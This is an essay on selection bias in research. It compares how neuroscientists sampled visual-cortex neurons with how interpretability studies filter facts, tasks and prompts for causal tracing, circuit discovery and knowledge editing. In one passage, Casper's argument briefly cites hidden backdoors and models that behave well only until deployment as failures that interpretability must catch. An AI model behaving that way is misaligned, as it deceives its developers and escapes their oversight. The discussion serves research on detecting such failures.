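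Selection can change a correlation in a similar way. For instance, Hase and colleagues found weak correlations between tracing effects and edit success, but they tested only facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. If this filter removed facts with weak tracing effects, it would leave less variation in those effects, which usually pulls a correlation towards zero. The correlation among less firmly known facts could be stronger or just as weak. The result is still a fair objection to using tracing to choose which layer to edit for each well-known fact, since the study tested those facts.

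### Similar errors with different causes

Cherry-picking means choosing results after seeing them, as when a researcher traces 50 facts, finds six with sharp peaks and prints those six as typical. In the 500-fact example, nobody looked at an outcome before choosing, and the researchers could have been honest. Publishing the filter before the experiment would have prevented cherry-picking, but it would not have removed any of the 12 points.

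The streetlight effect concerns which questions researchers take up. It is named after the joke about a man who dropped his keys elsewhere but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. The review *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini et al., 2005) gives an example. Researchers long tested visual neurons with spots, bars and gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), which suit the mathematics of simple linear systems. They were reluctant to use natural scenes, which seemed too variable to control. A study of gratings can be accurate about gratings, but treating it as a study of vision introduces selection bias, because the target population then includes natural scenes, which had no chance of being selected.

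Publication bias leaves out whole studies. Suppose twenty teams test whether tracing finds good layers to edit, each on a random sample of facts, and only the three teams with positive results publish. Every published study may be sound, but a reader who averages them will be misled. Carandini's review describes a milder version in neuroscience, where investigators who want to tell a story show when a theory explains the data but not when it fails, and editors can encourage a tidy picture of messy results.

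Distribution shift occurs when someone applies a result that is right for the population studied to a different population. For example, AlphaEdit's success on Llama 3 8B did not carry over to Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Researchers could not have predicted this even from a perfect sample of the facts in Llama, because the models were different.

These errors often occur together. A team may study fact triples because they are convenient, keep only those the model answers correctly, and show the clearest example in a figure. The errors are still worth separating because each has a different remedy.

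### The missing neurons in visual cortex

Neuroscientists faced a measurable version of this problem well before anyone traced a fact in a language model. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. For decades researchers studied it by lowering an electrode into an animal's brain and moving it until they picked up a neuron that responded to a pattern on a screen. They built a standard model from the neurons they found. In that model, each neuron acts roughly as a filter for a particular pattern, such as a bar at a certain angle and position.

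In the mid-2000s Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that this procedure favours conspicuous neurons. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen roughly estimated that it misses 5 to 10% of neurons because their electrical signals are too small for the electrode to pick up easily, and another 5 to 10% because they do not respond to the patterns on the screen. It misses a further 50 to 60% because they fire too rarely for an experimenter to notice them. Allowing for overlap between these groups, he thought 40% was a generous estimate of the share of neurons that researchers had adequately sampled.

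According to Carandini's review, energy estimates imply that neurons in primate cortex fire about once per second or less on average, yet many published recordings show rates well above that even when the animal is looking at nothing in particular. Olshausen illustrated how selection bias can raise the measured average, using an exponential distribution of firing rates in which most neurons fire rarely and a few fire a great deal. If the true average is one spike per second and experimenters notice only neurons that fire faster than that, they will find 37% of the population, and those neurons will average two spikes per second.

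The 85% in the title combines this estimate with a second one, that existing models explained about 30 to 40% of the variation in V1 neurons' responses to natural scenes. If researchers have sampled 40% of the neurons and can explain 30 to 40% of what those neurons do, they have accounted for about 12 to 16% of V1, which leaves about 85%. This is a rough calculation, and the contributors to the review disagreed about how well anyone understood V1.

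An estimate that researchers missed 60% of the neurons gives only $1-p$, one of the two quantities the bias identity requires. The other is how much the missed neurons differ from the recorded ones. If the quiet neurons follow the standard model as well as the active ones do, their absence distorts only the average firing rate. The review makes the same point more cautiously, stating that researchers may need to revisit their picture of a typical neuron *if* the missing ones are substantially different.

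### The Allen Institute's survey

To find out, someone had to record from neurons without first checking that they responded well to the stimuli. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023) explains that much of the foundational work had used stimuli that experimenters tuned by hand to suit each neuron, usually in one brain area at a time. The Allen Institute, a research organization, instead ran a standardized survey of six visual areas in mice, without a particular hypothesis. The mice watched gratings, photographs and film clips. They carried a protein that glows when a neuron is active, so a microscope could follow hundreds of neurons at once.

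Of the nearly 60,000 neurons the researchers analysed, fewer than 10% responded as the textbook model predicts, according to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work The Way We Thought*, which reprints a press account of the study. About two-thirds of the rest responded reliably to something, but in more specialized ways than the model allows. The other third were active but didn't respond reliably to anything the mice saw. When the researchers grouped the neurons by which stimuli they responded to reliably, the largest group was those that responded reliably to none.

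Saskia de Vries, who led the study, said that "those cells turn out to be a very small fraction" of the neurons in the cortex. She did not call the earlier work a mistake. Its claim still holds for some neurons but not for neurons in general, at least in mice. The classic experiments used cats and monkeys, whose vision is sharpest at the centre of their gaze, unlike that of mice. Some of the difference between the textbook account and the survey may therefore come from the change of species, which is distribution shift, but we can't tell how much from the survey.

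The survey's recording method also introduced selection. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, compared 41,578 neurons from the imaging survey with 11,030 that the institute had recorded with electrodes, using the same stimuli and closely matched procedures. They called a neuron responsive if it reacted significantly to at least a quarter of the presentations of its preferred stimulus. By this criterion, the electrode recordings had a larger share of responsive neurons for every type of stimulus, whereas neurons in the imaging data appeared more selective about what they responded to.

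Both methods distort the measured activity. Electrodes mostly pick up very active neurons, and they miss quiet ones or merge their signals with a neighbour's. The glowing protein exaggerates rapid bursts of firing and understates isolated spikes. Siegle and colleagues could only partly reconcile the two shares of responsive neurons, by simulating how the electrode data would have looked under the microscope and by leaving out neurons with low activity or contaminated signals. They had no independent record of the true activity, so they could describe how the methods differ but not say which was more accurate. The two methods did agree about which stimuli the neurons preferred, such as the speed and direction of a moving grating, so a biased sample can get one property wrong and another right.

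### Five inclusion rules applied to the same neurons

The Allen Institute published its data, which allowed a direct test of inclusion filters. Five earlier studies had compared visual areas in the mouse brain and reached conflicting results. Some found that neurons in an area called PM prefer faster-changing patterns than neurons in V1 do, and others found the opposite. The studies differed in many ways, including whether the mice were awake, and each used its own rule for deciding which neurons were responsive enough to count.

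*The Effect of Inclusion Criteria on the Functional Properties Reported in Mouse Visual Cortex* (Mesa, Waters and de Vries, 2021) applied all five rules to the same 16,923 neurons, so any difference between the results had to come from the rules. In the table, a response is the percentage by which a neuron's glow brightens.

| Rule for keeping a neuron | Kept in the original study | Kept in the Allen data |
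|---|---|---|
| Average response above 10% | 49% | 17.5% |
| Response above 5% and well above baseline on half of trials | 44% | 6.3% |
| Response differs from a blank screen in a statistical test | 8% | 29.6% |
| Average response above 6% and sufficiently reliable | 42% | 7.8% |
| Peak response above a low threshold | 41% | 94.7% |

Applied to the same neurons, the rules kept anywhere from 6% to 95% of them. The share that a given rule kept also varied between datasets. The last rule was moderately strict in its original study but kept nearly all the neurons here, probably because brightness depends on the fluorescent indicator and other experimental conditions. A filter on the probability of the correct answer is likely to vary in the same way between language models, passing many of a list's facts in a large model and few in a small one.

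Mesa and colleagues then replaced the five rules with a single adjustable one. They ranked neurons by how consistently each responded over 15 presentations of its preferred grating, and gradually added less consistent neurons to the analysis. Among the most consistent neurons, those in V1 preferred faster patterns than those in PM, but among the least consistent, the order was reversed. A third area, AL, differed from PM when the analysis included only the most consistent tenth of neurons, but had the same average when it included all of them. Other researchers have used differences of this kind as evidence for how the visual areas pass information to one another, so the choice of filter could affect those conclusions too.

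Other properties were less sensitive. Orientation selectivity, which measures how strongly neurons prefer one orientation of the stripes, changed little, and the ranking of the areas on it stayed much the same. This is because a neuron's preferred speed is whichever speed gave the largest response, so a few noisy trials can change it, whereas orientation selectivity is calculated from the responses to all eight directions. How much a filter biases the results therefore depends on the outcome being measured, and the same filter may badly distort one outcome and barely change another.

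Reducing measurement error did not remove this effect. Mesa and colleagues used half of the trials to find each neuron's preferred grating and the other half to measure its response, and repeated this cross-validation 50 times with different halves. Scores fell sharply for some noisy neurons that had looked perfectly selective for one direction of movement because they happened not to respond at all to the opposite direction. But the averages still changed about as much as before when the researchers included more neurons. Cross-validation improves the estimate for each neuron in the analysis, but it does not bring back the neurons that a filter has removed. Using more trials per neuron did not change the ranking of the areas either.

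Researchers still have a legitimate reason to filter, which is to keep random flickers of light out of the results, much as an interpretability researcher wants to keep out facts the model does not know. In the invented example, the missed facts had a known localization rate, so adding them gave the true answer. But the preference of a neuron that barely responds is poorly measured, so averaging over all 16,923 neurons reduces selection but adds noise.

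Mesa and colleagues doubt that inclusion rules explain all the disagreement among the five studies, since anaesthesia, indicators and stimuli differed too. They also could not say which ranking of V1 and PM is right, because nobody knows how much weight the areas receiving these signals give to unreliable neurons. They advise experimenters to choose a rule that suits their recordings and to check how the results change as the rule becomes stricter.

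## How studies choose their facts, tasks and examples

Mesa and colleagues could compare five inclusion rules because the five earlier studies had published them. Interpretability researchers also publish their rules, usually in an appendix. Following one fact through these rules shows how much knowledge they exclude before an experiment starts.

### How a fact gets into CounterFact

Hase and colleagues use the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain as an example. To be included in CounterFact, a fact like this had to be in ParaRel, an older dataset that pairs facts with hand-written prompts. The university, the relation and Spain also needed entries in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts.

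Meng and colleagues derived each CounterFact record from one ParaRel entry. The prompts come from templates shared by all facts with the same relation, so "___ plays the sport of" serves for LeBron James and every other athlete. The false object comes from another fact with the same relation, so an edit may change a university's location to Sweden but never to "physics". For the specificity test, the researchers searched Wikidata for other subjects with the same true object. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the search can return the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées.

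CounterFact's 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects but only 749 different objects. There are on average 645 records per relation, which implies about 34 relations, and about 29 records per object. This construction suits facts such as where an island is, which company made a video game or what sport someone plays, whose answers are short names that many subjects share. It excludes the reason a bridge collapsed, which takes several sentences to state. A substance's exact melting point is short enough, but few other substances share it, so the search for neighbours would find almost nothing.

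A template can also lose part of a fact's meaning. One record changes what Frank Jakobsen plays to "pastoral". In Wikidata, the word refers to pastoral music, but the prompt doesn't mention music. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL described Jakobsen's novels about pastoral landscapes, and GPT-J wrote about livestock grazing in meadows.

Meng and colleagues designed CounterFact to be difficult. Older tests often used new answers to which the model already assigned a high probability, whereas CounterFact's false objects usually start out less likely than the true ones. Its specificity test also uses subjects similar to the edited one, which an edit is most likely to disturb. These choices make the edits harder without making the facts more complex. Hase and colleagues describe such facts as "a basic form of factual knowledge" and warn that other forms may behave differently.

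### Two tests of whether a model knows a fact

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing only on facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. To find them, they had the model continue each template, always taking the most probable next token, and kept a fact if the right object appeared before any other capitalized word. The text up to the object then became the prompt, including any words the model had added. They drew their 1,000 facts at random from those that passed, but do not report how many failed.

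This rule can drop a fact even when the model's output contains the correct answer. If GPT-2 XL continued "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "the city of Madrid, Spain", the rule would drop the fact because "Madrid" comes before "Spain". The rule is looser for answers without a capital letter, so "guitar and piano" would pass for a pianist.

Meng and colleagues reused these prompts on GPT-J and on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, and dropped any for which the larger model predicted a different object. This is a sensible way to compare models on the same facts, and the traces looked similar. However, the comparison excluded facts that GPT-NeoX predicts correctly and GPT-2 XL does not. Those facts are probably more obscure on average, and the similarity may not extend to them.

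The paper describes this filter only for tracing. The editing tests evidently included facts that GPT-2 XL got wrong, because in 22.2% of the 7,500 records the model assigned the false object a higher probability than the true one before editing. The tracing and editing results therefore cover different sets of facts, although both sets come from CounterFact.

Hase and colleagues used a more generous rule, counting a fact as known if the true object appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens that GPT-J wrote, so "the city of Madrid, Spain" would pass. They started from about 10% of CounterFact, or roughly 2,000 facts, and kept the 652 (32.6%) that GPT-J completed correctly. Running one editing method at eight layers on those 652 facts could take about eight hours, so a small sample was more practical.

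Nobody knows how many of the other 1,350 or so facts GPT-J had learned. If it had learned a quarter of them, the study covered only about two-thirds of its target population.

For the erasure experiment, Hase and colleagues also kept only facts where GPT-J gave the true object a probability of at least 2%, because erasing an answer means lowering its probability, which can't fall much if it starts near zero. This removed another 163 facts and left 489, about a quarter of the original 2,000. For all 163, GPT-J had generated the correct object within 36 tokens but gave it less than a 2% probability of coming next.

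The main comparison between tracing and editing included those 163 facts. Tracing effects are hard to measure when the answer's probability is so small, and the resulting noise could have hidden a real link between tracing and editing. The erasure results count against that explanation, because they exclude these facts and tracing still predicted almost nothing.

### What makes a task suitable for circuit research

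Some researchers trace a whole computation instead of a single fact. They look for a circuit, a set of model components and connections that together carry out a task. A standard example is indirect object identification, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB* that it is one of the most studied tasks in the field because even small models achieve high accuracy on it.

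The task meets all the methods' requirements. The answer is a single token, so researchers can score the model by how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John". Switching the names in the sentence gives an obvious contrasting prompt, and copying internal activity from one prompt into the other shows which components account for the difference. The model is usually right, so researchers have a behaviour to explain. Small models can do the task, so researchers can test every connection separately, which takes too long in a large model.

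Choosing tasks with single-token answers excludes plans and explanations. Requiring a contrasting prompt makes it hard to study a request for a tactful letter of refusal, because it is unclear what the contrasting prompt would be. Requiring high accuracy excludes problems that a model solves only a third of the time, and using small models to limit expense excludes abilities that appear only in large ones.

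Even with a suitable task, the choice of contrast affects what researchers are studying. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the contrasting prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random name, which differs from producing the right name.

The choice of sentences also matters. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 prompts for this task and traced a separate circuit for each one that a model answered correctly. They combined 15 wordings with two name orders. John was always the giver, but half the prompts named Mary first and half named John first.

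One study found no single circuit for the task in any of three models. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to name order. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording, and in the larger Gemma-2 2B neither factor explained much. A researcher who tested GPT-2 Small with only one name order could find a clean circuit and miss the different one that the other order produces.

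### Averages that hide opposite effects

Using a mixture of sentences does not solve this problem if researchers report only the average. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of the right answer by 10 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 10 points on 30. The average is a 4-point rise, which looks like modest support for the hypothesis even though it is false for 30 of the prompts.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes two real cases. In one, a sparse-autoencoder feature seemed important for indirect object identification when the researchers averaged over all their sentences, but it was involved only in those where the giver's name comes before the recipient's.

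The other case concerns steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect increased smoothly, as the researchers wanted, but a "significant fraction" of individual examples moved the opposite way.

In this case, nobody had filtered out the awkward examples, but the average concealed them. The note recommends reporting the variance along with the average. A high variance would alert readers that the examples differ, though it would not show which ones or why. Removing examples until the variance falls would be worse, because it would add a new inclusion filter based on the outcome.

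### How many prompts an attribution graph explains

In 2025 Anthropic published a method that traces how a model answers an individual prompt and doesn't require researchers to define a task first. Researchers replace the model's MLPs with a network of more interpretable features, then produce an attribution graph, which maps the features that contributed to the answer and how they influenced one another. *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced the method, applied it to "simple behaviors of an 18-layer language model". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using a replacement network with 30 million features.

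In the introductory example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model first computed the state, Texas, and then the capital, while also using a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", as expected if the model uses the intermediate step.

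Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". The team also chose which prompts to try, so the success rate on ordinary prompts could be different.

When a study finds no evidence of a mechanism, the reason can also be unclear. In about half the poems they investigated, Lindsey and colleagues found features that represented a rhyme word before the model began the line. They found none in the other half, where the model may not have planned ahead or the replacement network may have lacked features for the planned words.

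Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic and four other organizations, later described replications on smaller public models. These reproduced many of the findings, including the intermediate step from Dallas to Texas, but in many cases too much of the model's activity fell outside the replacement features for researchers to trace the important steps. The group does not say how often this happened, so the original estimate of a quarter remains the best available. They also stress that each graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general.

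The time experts need to interpret results also influences which examples get studied. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, estimates that an experienced researcher can need about two hours to interpret the graph for one prompt. At that rate, a random sample of 100 prompts would take 200 hours, so researchers have a strong incentive to study a few promising ones. Birardi proposes an automated alternative but tested it on only five prompts, some of them again about capital cities.

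### Casper's case against cherry-picked tasks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to work out the computations inside a model. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper criticizes much of this research as "streetlight interpretability". Casper's argument has four premises.

1. Researchers choose their own models and tasks, and they rarely explain the choice.
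2. The tasks they choose have solutions simple enough for a person to guess in advance, which is seldom true of the problems that people need neural networks to solve.
3. Finding an explanation takes a great deal of expert labour, so the work does not extend easily to larger models and harder tasks.
4. Nobody will get to choose the failures that matter for safety, such as a hidden backdoor or a model that behaves well only until its developers deploy it.

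Casper concludes that success on the chosen tasks is weak evidence that the methods will find such failures, and that the field may never produce tools engineers can use if it continues this way.

Indirect object identification is a convenient task, but it is narrower than its name suggests. "Interpretability in the Wild", the paper that introduced it, explains GPT-2 Small's answers by a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Casper gives a counterexample in which Alice tells Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone the model must name. The right answer is Charlie, but the procedure would discard that name because it has already appeared twice. GPT-2 Small still answers correctly, so it can do something the explanation leaves out.

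To test interpretability methods on problems the solvers had not picked, Casper trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged others to recover the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn attempted both. The first network classified images by their distance from one image, giving one label to those very near or very far and another to those in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had developed detectors for that image and for its opposite, which gave a simple explanation of its answers.

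The second network, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. The solvers explained how it produced its labels but did not recover the rule that defined the classes, and argued that recovering it was not feasible. The network seemed to label each pair by comparing it with nearby pairs instead of computing anything like the rule. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". Two toy networks are too few to establish a success rate, and Casper's hint for the first let one person find its rule without looking inside the network. Still, the first result shows that a neat mechanism can turn up in a task the solvers did not choose for having one.

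A reader commenting on Casper's post defended toy problems as a way to try out new methods with fewer resources. More people can work on them, and researchers can isolate one difficulty at a time and later discard any method that does not scale. These are good reasons to begin with easy problems, and Casper does not object to exploratory work as such. But easy tests are mainly useful for ruling methods out, because a method that cannot explain a small network is unlikely to explain a large one. Success on a small network does not show that a method will scale.

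The other main reply is that existence claims don't need a representative sample. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as "existence proofs", and the experiment with Dallas is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can take an intermediate step without writing it down. But they also write that the model "routinely" uses several such steps, which is a claim about frequency that selected successes cannot support.

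Neither reply answers the premise that researchers choose their own cases, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that it applies to their own work. The point about dangerous failures also stands, because people looking for a backdoor can't choose which one is there. The premise about labour has weakened as automation has improved. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for thousands of prompts and automated much of the interpretation, though on a task that researchers already knew well.

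Many of the best-known tasks do have simple solutions, but the image classifier shows that selection does not explain every success. Casper's conclusion also depends on whether the methods do worse on other tasks, and researchers would have to test them the same way on both kinds of task to find out.

### What a shared benchmark fixes

Mueller and colleagues included indirect object identification and two-digit arithmetic in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) because researchers had studied these tasks extensively. They also included two multiple-choice tasks because these had not been studied as extensively. One asks about the colour of an object described in the prompt. The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions with an easy and a harder part.

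All teams using the benchmark work with the same prompts and contrasting prompts, so a team cannot improve its results by choosing a more convenient contrast. A private test set guards against methods that work only on the public examples. For indirect object identification, this set contains new names and objects.

The benchmark also fixes how researchers score a circuit. They keep the circuit's connections as they are and give every other connection the activity it would have had on the contrasting prompt. They then calculate

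$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one prompt's answer to the other's, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and use the area between the resulting curve and 1 as the score. Zero is perfect. Because the score covers every size, nobody can report only the size at which a method looks best.

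The results allow a small test of whether the popular tasks are easier. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method scored 0.00 (lower is better) on both indirect object identification and arithmetic, 0.11 on the colour questions and the easy science questions, and 0.18 on the harder science questions. Random circuits scored about 0.74 on all five tasks, so the methods found real structure in every task, but they found it most completely in indirect object identification and arithmetic, which researchers already favoured.

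That fits Casper's suspicion, but both of the little-studied tasks are multiple-choice, so the difference could come from the format. There was also hardly any difference in Gemma-2 2B, where the best scores were 0.02 on both indirect object identification and the colour questions, and 0.04 on the easy science questions.

A fixed list of tasks also keeps failures visible. One part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can find a particular variable inside a model, such as the 1 that a person carries when adding 17 and 25. If they have found it, replacing it with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Even at the best layer, Gemma gave the expected answer in at most 46% of cases and Llama in at most 66%. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma result no better than chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. By comparison,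 the best result for locating the chosen answer to an easy science question was 100%.

The models may not use a carried 1, or they may represent it in a form that these methods cannot detect. A team that chose its own examples might have left addition out. The benchmark reports the poor scores beside the good ones, which gives later researchers something to improve on.

Studies that use standard tasks still filter what they include. Mueller and colleagues used only names that are a single token in every model they tested. They left Gemma and Qwen out of the circuit tests on arithmetic because these models split numbers into separate digits. When testing for variables such as the carried 1, they discarded every example in which the model answered the original prompt or a contrasting prompt incorrectly.

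The table shows how often each model gave the right answer. An asterisk marks combinations that have no circuit results in the paper's main comparison.

| Model | Indirect object | Colour questions | Addition | Subtraction | ARC, easy | ARC, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 92% | 95% | 89% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 82% | 100% | 74%* | 62%* | 79% | 59%* |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 30%* | 33%* | 73%* | 58%* |
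| GPT-2 Small | 92% | 6%* | 0%* | 9%* | 3%* | 3%* |

Counting addition and subtraction as one task, the comparison covers 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and the model did badly in most of the missing ones. GPT-2 Small, which researchers have studied extensively, appears only for indirect object identification. The table of circuits has no entry for Qwen on the harder science questions, although Qwen answers 58% of them correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Leaving out a task is reasonable when a model cannot do it at all. Mueller and colleagues suggest that future versions could also try to explain when models fail.

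## Are facts about famous subjects easier to edit?

Fame biases a study only if the study's filters favour famous subjects and facts about those subjects behave differently from other facts. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good. Studies of editing have conflicting results on the second, even about the direction of the difference.

### Ways to measure fame

Researchers have to measure popularity through proxies. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which describes a way to build test sets with a chosen mix of popular and obscure entities, uses the page views, incoming links, edits and length of an entity's Wikipedia article, and the number of Wikidata triples that include the entity. Other researchers count the documents that mention both a fact's subject and its object. This count, called co-occurrence, comes closer to measuring how often the fact itself appeared in a model's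 training data.

The proxies for fame are only weakly correlated. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three of them for 35,868 entities: page views in 2024, mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and the number of facts in their database with the entity as their object. Pairwise rank correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.35. ESPN and Dell Technologies, for example, were each the object of at least 15 facts but appeared only once in the sampled articles.

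Studies also differ in whether they measure the fame of a fact's subject or its object. The fact that a little-known village is in France could therefore count as unpopular in one study and popular in another.

### How much models know about famous subjects

Most tests of a model's knowledge use questions that researchers have chosen. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead asked models to list as many facts as they could about an entity. They drew entities at random from Wikipedia, sorted them into three tiers by number of Wikidata statements, and tested 200 from each tier. Another language model compared the answers with facts from Wikipedia and other web pages.

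Recall is the share of these reference facts that the model's list covers, and precision is the share of the model's statements that the sources support.

| Wikidata statements | Share of entities | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall | Llama 4 Scout recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 62% | 24.2% | 75.7% | 26.4% | 7.5% |
| 20 to 49 | 33% | 28.5% | 74.5% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
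| 50 or more | 5% | 38.7% | 79.2% | 36.2% | 8.1% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 judged triples, so the sampling error is roughly three points either way. GPT-5.4 gave more of the reference facts about popular entities, with recall rising 14.5 points from the lowest popularity tier to the highest, far more than chance would explain. Its precision changed little, so its statements about obscure entities were nearly as accurate. Llama 4 Scout listed few facts about entities in any tier.

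Part of the rise in recall may come from the prompt, which told the models that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones only 5 or 10. Recall also depends on whether a model outputs the facts it has stored. In another test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect was deliberate abstention. But they excluded entities with very short articles or fewer than ten Wikidata statements, so the gap between famous entities and truly obscure ones could be larger.

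The link between popularity and knowledge is weaker for the kind of short facts used in editing research. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) found that popularity correlated with correct recall at only about 0.1 to 0.3 within most types of relation. Recall also depended heavily on the prompt. Llama-2-7B-chat completed 31.8% of CounterFact facts correctly from the bare prompt and 57.0% when the prompt included instructions and worked examples. A filter using the bare prompt would therefore have dropped facts that the model could get right, and these made up at least a quarter of the dataset. Some of the extra correct answers may have been guesses, however.

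Famous subjects also make up less of CounterFact than its usual examples suggest. Ma and colleagues found that it had more entities with about 100 to 1,000 monthly page views, whereas two popular question-answering datasets had more with 10,000 to 100,000. A known-fact filter applied to CounterFact therefore favours the better-known subjects in a fairly obscure set.

### Frequency and clean encoding

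The most direct test of whether models encode common facts more cleanly comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or the instrument a musician plays. For each one, they tried to replace much of the model's computation with a single linear function,

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

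where $s$ is the hidden state at the subject in a middle layer and $o$ is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object. They estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of the relation. If the same function gives "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens, the model encodes that relation in a simple and uniform way.

Their main score, causality, measures how often the researchers can use the function to change the model's answer, for example by altering the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar". In the OLMo models, whose training data is public, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together in training. Its correlations with subject frequency and object frequency alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. In the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, relations consistently scored above 0.9 when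 their subject-object pairs co-occurred at least about 1,000 times on average. In GPT-J, the threshold was about 2,000.

A model can answer questions about a relation correctly without encoding it cleanly. When the prompt included five examples, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 44%. This relation is rare, with stars and their constellations co-occurring about 21 times on average. A filter that keeps only facts the model knows would let most of these facts through, so a study using one would miss this case only if it left the relation off its list.

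However, the study compares different relations, and stars differ from countries in more than frequency. It does not show that Paris is encoded more cleanly than a small town within the same relation. A linear function can also involve many units, since $s$ is an entire hidden state. The study therefore supports a link between frequency and simple encoding, which is not quite the same as localization.

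### Edits to famous and unfamous subjects

Pan and colleagues directly compared edits to facts about famous and unfamous subjects, using about 2,000 items from a dataset of news quiz questions. They measured fame by monthly Wikipedia page views. They also sorted facts by whether the model could produce the answer before the edit. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded.

| Model and method | Famous | Unfamous | Known | Unknown |
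|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 88 | 82 | 84 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 48 | 42 | 42 | 49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlphaEdit | 82 | 76 | 82 | 87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MEMIT | 64 | 55 | 67 | 73 |

Facts about famous subjects were easier to edit in every row, and so were facts the model did not know. These two effects should partly offset each other, because models tend to know more about famous subjects. If both results hold, fame must help by more than six points when AlphaEdit changes facts that Llama 3.1 knows equally well. Separate results for each combination of fame and prior knowledge would have settled the matter, but Pan and colleagues did not report them.

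They also gave no group sizes or error bars. If the 2,000 items split evenly, the six-point gap for AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 9 points. If only 100 of the items had famous subjects, the interval would include zero.

More seriously, the results are inconsistent. For MEMIT on Llama 3.2, the overall success rate must be between 55% and 64% if the items are grouped by fame, but between 67% and 73% if they are grouped by familiarity. One set of edits cannot have both averages, so the two comparisons must use different items or different scoring. AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 has the same problem, with a success rate of at most 79% on any type of question but 82% on even the unfamous items. The direction of the fame gap may still be right, but there is little reason to trust its exact size.

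Pan and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because famous entities have well-defined pathways that editing methods can "more easily pinpoint and modify". But they did not trace where the model stores these facts, and edit success is a poor guide to where a fact is stored. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also normally change the same preset layers for every fact, so they do not need to pinpoint individual memories.

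Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation, that a single pass may be too weak for some obscure facts. When they applied AlphaEdit five times to each fact in Llama 3.1, success on facts about obscure subjects rose from 82% to 87%, while success on facts about famous ones stayed at 88%. The extra passes closed most of the gap without any better information about where the facts were stored.

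### Evidence in the other direction

Ma and colleagues found that popular facts were harder to edit. They edited CounterFact facts with ROME and MEMIT and sorted the facts by three proxies for popularity: the subject's page views, its number of Wikidata links, and the number of two-step Wikidata paths between the subject and the object. On the original prompts, edit success stayed high and fell only slightly as popularity rose.

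The decline was much steeper on reworded prompts. For the most popular facts, ROME's success rate was about 14 points below its average when popularity was measured by page views, 21 points below by links and 9 points below by paths. For MEMIT, the gaps were 11, 13 and 7 points. All three proxies showed a decline, but ROME's was more than twice as large by links as by paths.

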